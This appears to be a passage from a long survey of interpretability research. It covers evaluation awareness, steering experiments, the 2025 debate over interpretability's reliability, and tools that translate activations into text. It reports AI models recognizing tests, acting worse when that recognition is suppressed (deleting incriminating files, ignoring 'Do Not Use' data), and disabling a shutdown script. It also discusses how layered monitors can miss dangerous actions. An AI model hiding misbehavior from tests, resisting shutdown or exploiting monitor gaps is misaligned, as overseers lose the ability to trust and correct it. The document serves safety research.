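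If a model writes down its suspicions that it is being tested, researchers can study them without looking inside the model. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert behavior increased when they removed remarks about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such remarks. But editing text cannot remove a suspicion that the model never wrote down, which was the kind that worried Anthropic.

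### How often the model mentioned a test

In about 13% of its conversations with Anthropic's automated auditor, an AI agent that acts out test scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because it suspected a test or a trick. Some of these suspicions were reasonable. One simulated user kept stating a strong opinion and then reversing it as soon as the model replied, and the model pointed out that people don't change their minds like that. Filtering out needlessly unrealistic messages from the auditor reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behavior by about 5%.

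The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was one of two outside organizations that tested an early snapshot of the model. In AISI's scenarios, the model learns that it will be replaced. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when AISI asked it to classify situations as tests or real use, it did about as well as earlier models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) later measured the two separately, as unprompted and prompted awareness. Anthropic thought that the model might have been able to recognize tests from early on, and that training had made it more inclined to consider whether it was in one.

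Apollo Research found that Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to testing in 58% of cases, up from 22% for Opus 4.1. It observed no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5, whereas comparison models deceived in up to 12% of cases, depending on the task. Apollo could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason.

### Finding the representations

The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early snapshot with the finished model, much as OpenAI had compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. They ran both versions on honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The latent whose activity grew most between the two responds to fake or suspicious content. Latents for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also became more active on various misalignment tests, while activity on ordinary documents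 barely changed. On the honeypots, the researchers measured the latents only on the prompts, so the latents could not have been responding to the model's own remarks.

Another method compared the models' outputs. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4:

amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

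With α at 1, the amplified model mentioned tests more often and sooner, including in a scenario where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. This suggests that the ordinary model may represent some situations as tests without saying so.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

To test whether these representations affected behavior, the researchers steered against 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE latents: the four above and six others for subjects such as fantasy, dreams and tests from fate or God. The other four each came from a single pair of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt stated that the assistant was an AI undergoing testing, and the second that it was having a conversation with a user. The researchers subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's to get a direction, then steered the model away from it at every token.

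In one honeypot, the model works for a company and learns from emails that it has been sharing the company's proprietary techniques with students. A scan will soon find the evidence, but during a maintenance window the model can delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused emphatically. When researchers suppressed the testing direction, it completed its routine tasks and deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, so it may have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

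| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most effective steering | Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but most left misaligned actions at 0% or raised them only to 1–5%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misaligned actions in roughly 1,000 responses, so a strong push in an arbitrary direction is not enough to make the model misbehave. The control is less exact for the four directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not standardize the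 lengths of those directions.

Anthropic's researchers repeated the experiment with 50 of the automated auditor's scenarios. Suppressing the latent for fake content or the direction for "fictional" as opposed to "real" increased several kinds of concerning behavior, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of suppressing random latents. In one scenario, the model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" and admitted that this broke the rules. In another, it kept a mine at full production while the runoff poisoned nearby villagers. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own.

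The most effective steering undid about three-quarters of the model's improvement over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, but only a small part of it on research sabotage. The remaining difference on the honeypots, two or three cases in 100, could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some but not all of the improvement. The steered final model did not behave worse than Sonnet 4 in any of the experiments, although an earlier snapshot sometimes did.

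### A useful result from a simple method

This was an important precedent for people who hoped that interpretability would help with safety. Evidence from a model's internals had become part of the pre-release assessment of a commercial model, and it was relevant to a question that ordinary tests could not settle, because the model's ability to recognize tests put their results in doubt. Anthropic recommended that such audits become standard.

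People who doubted that anyone would fully understand a large model could also cite the result as support. It did not require a complete list of features or a circuit, and Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand the mechanism. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) emphasized that the successful method was subtracting activations on one pair of prompts, and used the case to argue for simpler methods. That account leaves out the SAE, which the researchers had used to identify which representations were growing and which supplied one of the two most effective directions in the auditor's scenarios.

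### How far the steering results can be trusted

The researchers could count how often the model mentioned a test, but not how often it still recognized one without saying so. Some directions may affect what the model says more than what it recognizes, and suppressing one representation may leave others that serve the same function. If so, the model would misbehave more than 8–9% of the time on honeypots it believed were entirely real.

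Steering could also make the model look worse than it is. The steered model deleted the incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual for misbehavior without steering. Anthropic suggested that steering might have made the model take every action a scenario offers, or might have impaired its reasoning. The steering directions might also have mixed the idea of a test with something related to ethics, although the prompt pairs did not mention good or bad behavior. Because these errors could make the measured rate too high or too low, 8–9% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate in real situations.

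*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that such directions are specific. Steering the open model gpt-oss-20b with features related to sycophancy increased its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. A model might also detect the steering itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect when a researcher had added a direction to their activations, and the best detected 95.5% of cases with no false alarms. These models were specially trained for the task, though, and detecting the steering did not help them resist it.

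The evidence from unsteered behavior was weaker. The researchers drew 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot and checked whether the four latents that had grown in training could predict which responses were misaligned. When the model had not mentioned a test, the latents did only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of why the model behaved well in one case and badly in another.

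The zeros in the table are also less conclusive than they look. A model that misbehaved in 3% of such situations would still have about a 5% chance of taking no misaligned actions in 100 independent trials. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so the results may reveal little about behavior in unfamiliar situations. In the discussion around *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, one writer argued that evaluation awareness could not be the main explanation, because some tests were indistinguishable from ordinary use. Another replied that this was weak evidence against scheming, since a schemer would usually do best to misbehave only very rarely. Steering against the idea of a test would not necessarily expose such a model, because it might be waiting for a particular opportunity, not just for the tests to end.

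### Newer models

The problem soon affected which results developers could publish. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it decided not to report full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, because the model had recognized all three as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of a later model. Longterm Wiki identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

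Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the model's system card, suppressing the model's awareness of tests made it cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. This matches the pattern in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behavior had so far been modest.

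The frequency with which a model mentions tests has become a less useful measure of whether it recognizes them. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a shift toward awareness that models do not verbalize, possibly because Anthropic had accidentally trained some of them on their written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model mentioned tests about as often as earlier models did. But a tool that translates activations into text suggested that an early snapshot of the model had treated a long emotional-support conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody in it had mentioned grading.

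In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (November 2026), cheema reported the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI judge working from the model's internals concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objected that Anthropic had given little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

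A small outside experiment gives a partial answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a sentence from an earlier post and added it to a honeypot prompt. The sentence stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice called the result very tentative and tried only this one change to the prompt because such tests are expensive.

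OpenAI tracks "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. According to Forkast, OpenAI reported more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, never exploited a honeypot that Sol had exploited most of the time. However, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra reasoned about grading in at least half of those runs. OpenAI cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

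Recognizing a test does not always improve a model's behavior. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes research by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it regarded a scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. In one case, it reasoned that blackmail was the solution to the puzzle. Anthropic also found cases in which the early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 seemed to regard an environment as fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. In such cases m₁ is higher than m₂, and the test makes the model look more dangerous than it would be in real use. Testers therefore need to know both whether a model has recognized a test and what it thinks the test is for.

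## The 2025 dispute over reliability and Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers had a real chance of building a scan that would reveal the inner workings of an AI model. Anthropic had just published its circuit tracing results and its audit of a model with a planted objective. In May, Neel Nanda replied in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that no current line of research was likely to produce highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people. By December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and was judging its work by results on specific tasks.

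### A medical scan for AI

Amodei hoped developers would eventually be able to give a model a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Like doctors using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), they would scan a model, treat the problems they found and scan it again. He expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic releases its most capable models.

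Amodei argued that nobody programs the behavior of a generative AI system directly, so developers struggle to rule out unintended harmful behavior. He compared questioning a model to detect deception with asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

The same opacity makes it hard to settle how serious the danger is. According to Amodei, nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. The debate rested on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathized with both reactions. He also expected more ordinary benefits from interpretability. It might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and let lenders use AI for mortgage decisions, which the law requires them to explain.

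Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. Anthropic's nearer goal was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called this a race, and wanted more researchers to enter the field and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of one or two years could give democratic countries time to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. By his own dates, that lead would be too short unless reliable diagnosis came early or powerful AI came late.

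Some of the progress he cited was smaller than it sounded. He wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. But the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million working latents, or 1.2% of a billion. His optimism depended more on circuit tracing and the March audit than on the number of features found.

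The 2027 goal is also weaker than verifying alignment. If a tool that detects just over half of all hidden goals found none in a model, a 10% risk that the model had one would fall only to about 5%. A tool could even detect most model problems without finding any hidden goals, since most problems might be of other kinds, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks.

### Nanda's objections

Nanda accepted that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could fake any output, but he disputed the inference that researchers should look inside the model for reliable evidence. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he called this an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning that people held black-box tests to a strict standard that they did not apply to interpretability.

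He thought interpretability would fall short of that standard even if no model ever tried to hide its thoughts. SAEs and similar tools produce errors, and researchers can misread what the tools find. Because nobody knows the correct description of a network's internals, researchers must rely on indirect measures of progress, which vary in quality. Most of the best results came from toy models or older language models, and applying the methods to newer ones would probably require a lot of work by AI systems, which could also make mistakes.

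Nanda also expected that much of a network would be hard to explain neatly. Models seem to have some clean structure and a "long tail" of special-case rules and half-learned behavior. He guessed that important abilities, including deception, would be part of the clean structure, but he could not be sure. A researcher who explained all of that structure might therefore still miss something in the tail.

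This makes it very hard to prove that a model has no mechanism for deception. Nanda was more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but wrote that failing to do so "tells us little". He asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be confident they had not missed such a mechanism. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the available tools could not read them, though this is probably harder than faking an answer.

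In a footnote, Nanda suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, though he said his argument did not depend on the exact figure. Even testing for that standard would be hard. To be 95% confident that a method catches at least 99.9% of dangerous models, a researcher would have to try it on about 3,000 independent examples without a miss (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). AuditBench, by comparison, has 56 models, all with planted behaviors. The same arithmetic applies to black-box tests, and Nanda did not think they could reach high reliability either. He doubted that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

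Nanda originally wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. After rereading Amodei's essay, he apologized and added a correction saying that the essay did not explicitly make that claim. He still rejected the weaker claim that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

Nanda's pessimistic forecast was about research by people, but he did not feel able to predict what would happen if large numbers of highly capable AI systems worked on interpretability. They might, for example, examine every latent in a dictionary. One person spending five minutes on each of the 12 million working latents for Claude 3 Sonnet would need about 500 years of full-time work, but many AI systems working in parallel could finish much sooner. Nanda thought it might be better to use such systems to oversee more capable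 ones.

### Several imperfect safeguards

Nanda proposed combining interpretability with other methods that are likely to miss different things. This could help even if interpretability were less accurate than the alternatives. Suppose that a monitor reading the chain of thought catches 80% of dangerous actions and a linear probe catches 50%:

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 80% |
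| Both check everything, and their misses are independent | 90% |
| Both check everything, but the probe catches only what the monitor also catches | 80% |
| The monitor checks only what the probe flags, and their misses are independent | 40% |

These percentages are invented, but they show that the benefit depends on how developers arrange the checks. Nanda suggested using probes, which need little compute, as a first layer that triggers more resource-intensive checks. The whole system can then catch only what the probes flag, so developers would have to set them to flag almost anything suspicious and tolerate many false alarms.

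He also thought interpretability could strengthen black-box tests, for instance by making a model believe that a test is real, and help researchers investigate strange incidents. If a model put a security flaw in important code, interpretability could suggest explanations for researchers to check by other means. Less obvious black-box methods include questioning many copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies and fine-tuning a model to be more forthcoming.

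One commenter thought this gave black-box methods too much credit, because developers train a commercial model's text heavily to make it sound friendly, whereas researchers put much less work into the outputs of their model organisms. In commercial models, internals might therefore be much more trustworthy relative to outputs than academic tests suggest. Nanda agreed in principle. The replication of the March audit supports the concern, since two black-box methods almost stopped working after the researchers trained the model more thoroughly to conceal its objective. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organization FAR.AI, likewise argues that black-box monitoring has structural limits and that methods using a model's internals are more promising.

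Another commenter, who works on containing AI systems that may be misaligned, was more skeptical than Nanda. This commenter doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people that the model was deceptive, and expected that future models might reason in a form people cannot read. Such reasoning would also weaken the chain-of-thought monitoring that Nanda favored.

### Whether understanding 99.9% of a model would suffice

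A third commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* proposed a way to avoid having to prove that a model contains no deception. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood, leaving out any deception mechanism in the remaining 0.1%. The reduced model might still be good enough to do research, or to supervise work on the rest.

Researchers would then no longer need to prove that the original model contains nothing dangerous, because they would not use it. But they would need explanations good enough to run in its place. Another participant replied that existing explanations accounted for at most roughly 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain.

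The participant based this partly on causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues designed to measure how well an explanation fits a model (*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*). Researchers first state what information each part of the model carries and how the model combines it. They then replace activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if this explanation is right. For instance, if a part is supposed to record only whether a word starts with S, swapping its activation on "short" for its activation on "sand" should make no difference. If the model then performs worse, the part must carry something that the explanation leaves out.

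Nanda replied that even 99.9% might not be enough, given how researchers currently use the word "understand". An SAE's reconstruction could carry unnoticed information in the exact strengths of its latents, or through latents that mean something other than their labels suggest. Many rules that each make sense could also combine to produce something unexpected. He thought there was probably more than a 0.1% chance that a superintelligence could smuggle something harmful into a system that people thought they understood. That risk alone would use up the margin for error in his 99.9% standard.

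He allowed that a stricter definition of understanding might solve some of this. His main concern was whether anyone could achieve understanding in that sense, and he thought the proposal could plausibly help if someone did.

### DeepMind's pragmatic strategy

Google DeepMind set out its new strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, which turned Nanda's doubts into advice about which research to do. It advised researchers to start with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI go well, and then find a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that indicates progress toward that goal. If the North Star is detecting hidden goals in future systems, the proxy task could be an audit like Anthropic's. Success on a good proxy task would convince researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

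Understanding can count as success if it leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, a researcher who thinks a particular cue makes a model deceptive can predict that removing the cue will stop the deception. The team wanted predictions about behavior. Showing that a steering direction changes how often a model attempts blackmail is better evidence than showing that a latent has a plausible label.

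DeepMind's team advised researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering and probing, and to turn to complicated ones only if those failed. It called this "method minimalism". The team said curiosity could still guide a project, but that the researcher should set a time limit in advance. It aimed for promising signs within two weeks and recommended extending the limit no more than once if the researcher had found no proxy task.

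This strategy covers more than mechanistic interpretability. Google DeepMind distinguishes four kinds of work, and its team now does three of them:

| | To understand or explain behavior | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Using internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Monitoring with probes, steering |
| Using inputs and outputs | Reading the chain of thought, forcing the opening of a reply | Standard machine learning |

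The team no longer thought that methods using a model's internals were inherently more rigorous. It attributed rigor to researchers trying to disprove their own hypotheses and combining evidence from several sources.

### Reasons for abandoning full reverse-engineering

The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but seemed highly unrealistic. The scores improved, but the team could not say how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let anyone do. It felt that it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation readable, and much more once it tested them on tasks.

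Several technical obstacles also made a full account of a network seem remote. Models appear to spread features across layers, and SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Networks also compensate for disabled parts, which distorts experiments. If one part contributes 10 points to a score and other parts make up 7 when researchers disable it, the score falls by only 3, and the part looks less important than it was. Models designed to be interpretable seemed unlikely to become cheap enough for leading developers to use.

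Meanwhile, the models had become harder to explain in full and more interesting to study. They now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and interact over many turns, so explaining how they produce one token covers only a small part of what they do. They also show behavior that researchers could previously discuss only in theory, such as reward hacking and recognizing tests. Google DeepMind saw the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognizing tests as an example for the new approach to follow, because it helped even though researchers' understanding was very incomplete.

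The team regarded reverse-engineering as one bet among several and did not call for an end to it, but argued that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. It answered "Maybe?" to the objection that it was giving up, and conceded that in a strict technical sense it was. It did not think near-complete reverse-engineering was necessary for advanced AI to go well.

### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

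In one of the team's own investigations, for example, the North Star was to be able to tell whether apparently misaligned behavior has a harmless explanation. The proxy task was to explain why a model sometimes resisted being shut down.

In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of math problems in a computer terminal and had to enter a command to get each new one. It then learned that the next command would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all. The shutdown script was also in the terminal, and the model sometimes disabled it, occasionally even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown.

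The researchers began by reading Gemini's chain of thought, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the model. It could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. They tested this explanation by adding to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, after which Gemini always complied. They did not go on to use tools that examine the model's internals, which would have been expensive to apply to a model of that size.

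The experiment is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in this setting, since a model with such a drive would have had a reason to disobey the clearer instruction too. It is weaker evidence against the model resisting only when it thinks nobody will mind or notice. The explanation also may not hold for other models, since Palisade Research found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialize in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind's researchers could not examine those models, but speculated that training on programming had made the models treat the script as a puzzle.

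### The defense of ambitious interpretability

Later the same week, Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argued that researchers should keep aiming to fully understand neural networks. Gao, an OpenAI researcher, had led the 2024 study of an SAE trained on GPT-4. He did not claim the field was close to this goal. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes him as saying in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

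Gao compared black-box tests to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a few bits of information, and together they can mislead. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the running program, can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. He thought mechanistic understanding would be especially useful for questions that are hard to settle from behavior alone, such as whether a model is scheming.

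His other main argument, about future systems, was that developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes might break it. If they only know that it has worked so far, it may fail without warning. Gao wrote that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that people who use them are hoping they last long enough.

He also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature activates, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanation, and see whether the model performs as well. They can also test a proposed circuit with causal scrubbing. Every existing method scored "precisely zero" on the strongest tests that Gao and others could devise, so researchers had to use weaker tests. Gao took this to mean that the field had a demanding way to measure its progress. The zero scores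 also show that existing methods were far from producing explanations good enough for verification.

As evidence of progress, he compared circuits for behaviors of similar complexity. The 2022 analysis of how GPT-2 small chooses between names involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and did not try to explain the MLPs. Gao's group had since found circuits with about half a dozen channels and neurons, which a person could often understand completely in a day. These circuits also passed a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value on general text rather than on text from the task.

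Gao acknowledged that the comparison is not quite fair, because his group trained new, sparser models that were easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers had studied an existing one. His group's approach resembles training models without superposition, a strategy Anthropic's team had given up in 2023. Circuit sparsity cannot itself scale to leading models, but Gao hoped it could lead to a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Lessons from that model might help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. He conceded that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible, but thought the possible benefits justified the attempt.

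In a reply to the post, one commenter questioned what full understanding could mean. The commenter argued that a person cannot hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Someone who studies only the details relevant to one question still has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which again requires knowing the whole model. If Gao settled for explanations that are only more robust than those from simpler methods, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, because it seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

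Another commenter gave a different reason for continuing ambitious interpretability. Many pragmatic methods find a warning signal and then try to reduce it, which can train a model to hide the signal. Ambitious methods could remain useful for longer, because explaining what went wrong might let developers correct the cause instead. This commenter expected ambitious methods to need perhaps ten years of work and a great deal of AI labor. Whether that approach is reasonable depends heavily on how soon dangerous systems arrive, and DeepMind's team gave special weight to the possibility that they would arrive within two to five years.

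*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both Gao and Nanda, argued that each side had identified something important and missed something. It agreed with the pragmatic side that research needs to be based on actual behavior and data.

### Task scores and scientific understanding

Some critics worried more about how a focus on tasks would affect science than about reverse-engineering. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that the most important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that their uses are almost impossible to foresee. He said that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have been worse off if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from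 more incremental work, which could substantially reduce the risks of AI.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, made a similar case at a December workshop. In the published version, *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), he compared pragmatic interpretability to making spectacles in Venice around 1600. Spectacles were very useful, and so was the spyglass, which gave early warning of distant ships. But Galileo pointed his telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found evidence that changed people's view of the universe. Bau thought AI offered a similar chance to investigate what thinking is. After a reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, Bau added that Galileo had been pursuing a major question of his time, whether the Earth moves around the Sun.

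DeepMind's post had anticipated this objection. It granted that undirected science might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and that some researchers should pursue it, but argued that the field already had too much of it because many researchers find it appealing. It also described a successful team that works differently, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet 4.5 study. The group explores a question freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. One of Lindsey's projects began by asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. It eventually found a direction in the model's activations that researchers could use to try to make models more resistant to jailbreaks.

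Under DeepMind's usual limits, a researcher might have dropped that project after two to four weeks. DeepMind's team thought looser rules could work for Lindsey's group because the group has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, where there is more to discover.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), objected to combining interpretability tools with task scores. A method can increase understanding without improving a result such as how often a monitor catches deception, and the reverse is also possible. When both standards apply, Yogesh expects the task score to take priority because it is easier to see. Researchers then do the extra work of studying internals while competing with black-box methods that skip it, and the projects that survive are the ones with good scores, whether or not they explain anything. Yogesh concluded that researchers should commit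 either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

This risk is plausible, but the two aims can overlap. An investigator who correctly predicts how a model will respond to a new situation earns a good score and also has some evidence of understanding the model. The objection is stronger against tools that produce useful answers without showing how they got them, such as Yogesh's main example, a tool that translates activations into text.

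A proxy task can also reward the wrong thing. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favorable review of DeepMind's strategy, warned of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimize for it. DeepMind gave the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a test but fail on a model that deceives strategically. The team advised researchers to keep asking how a proxy might differ from what they care about, and to replace it when it no longer tracks the goal.

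The simplest method that works today may be among the first to stop working. One commenter gave the example of forcing a model to begin its reply with words such as "My secret plan is". This can reveal secrets now, partly because current models do not expect the trick, but more capable models may learn to recognize it. The commenter suggested training a model organism to know about the trick and then comparing methods on it. A respondent from DeepMind's side accepted model organisms built to test one specific prediction about future models, but preferred to study problems that arise in real models and doubted that open-ended exploration of artificial ones would lead to discoveries that generalize.

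## Translating internal activity into text at Anthropic, 2025–2026

Yogesh's main example, a tool that translates activations into text, belongs to a family of methods that Anthropic researchers and their collaborators developed from late 2025. SAEs and attribution graphs produce long lists of latents that people must interpret, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that such tools "don't speak for themselves". The newer methods produce words directly. Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations, natural language autoencoders describe those activations in a few short paragraphs, and the Jacobian lens lists words that those activations make the model more likely to say.

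These tools helped Anthropic trace at least one strange behavior to faulty training data. Analyses of activations also gave the company weak evidence about what its models were thinking when they broke into real computer systems in 2026. The tools' descriptions are easy to read, but researchers have found it hard to establish when those descriptions are true.

### Activation oracles

Earlier projects had trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, but only on narrow tasks. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to build general-purpose versions of these models in *Activation Oracles*. Four of the paper's authors later worked on Anthropic's natural language autoencoders.

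To train an oracle, researchers run the target model on some text and record its activations. They insert these into the oracle together with a question in ordinary language, then adjust the oracle's weights to make the correct answer more likely. This requires questions with known answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the three usual sources:

- a set of conversations about activations, where the answers are known from the text that produced them, such as the target model's instructions
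- classification tasks with two possible answers
- passages of web text, where the oracle receives some activations and has to predict the tokens that came before or after them

The last task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on tasks very different from the training data. Even narrowly trained oracles often generalized well, and each additional kind of training data consistently improved performance.

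One demonstration used a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which it had to lead the user to guess the word "tree" without writing it. Given the model's activations, the oracle identified both the aim of the game and the secret word. The oracle could not have copied the word from the model's replies, although a good guesser might have worked it out from the hints.

That possibility is part of a general problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* points out that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text alone. If a user mentions being a doctor, the oracle may recover that sentence and correctly report the user's profession, but anyone with the transcript could do the same. A high score on such questions therefore isn't evidence that the oracle can detect a thought the model has not written down.

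The 2026 paper proposes several improvements as a partial solution, including activations from more layers and tokens, a better set of conversations, and training on text written by the target model. It says the largest gains are likely to come from a better unlabeled training task. Szablewski and colleagues found, using planted quirks, that an oracle's success also depends heavily on how a model acquired its flaw.

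### Natural language autoencoders

Nobody knows the correct answers to questions about a model's unspoken thoughts, so an oracle has to learn from easier questions with known answers and generalize. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text.

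An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer V receives an activation h in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

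share explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

Both models begin as copies of the target model, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer under study. Training them directly was unstable because the verbalizer had never seen an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore trained both models on summaries first. They cut off passages at random points, had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text before each cut, and recorded the target model's activation at the last token. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This brought the share of variance explained to about 0.3–0.4.

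In each round of the main training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning favors the descriptions that led to the smallest errors, and the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

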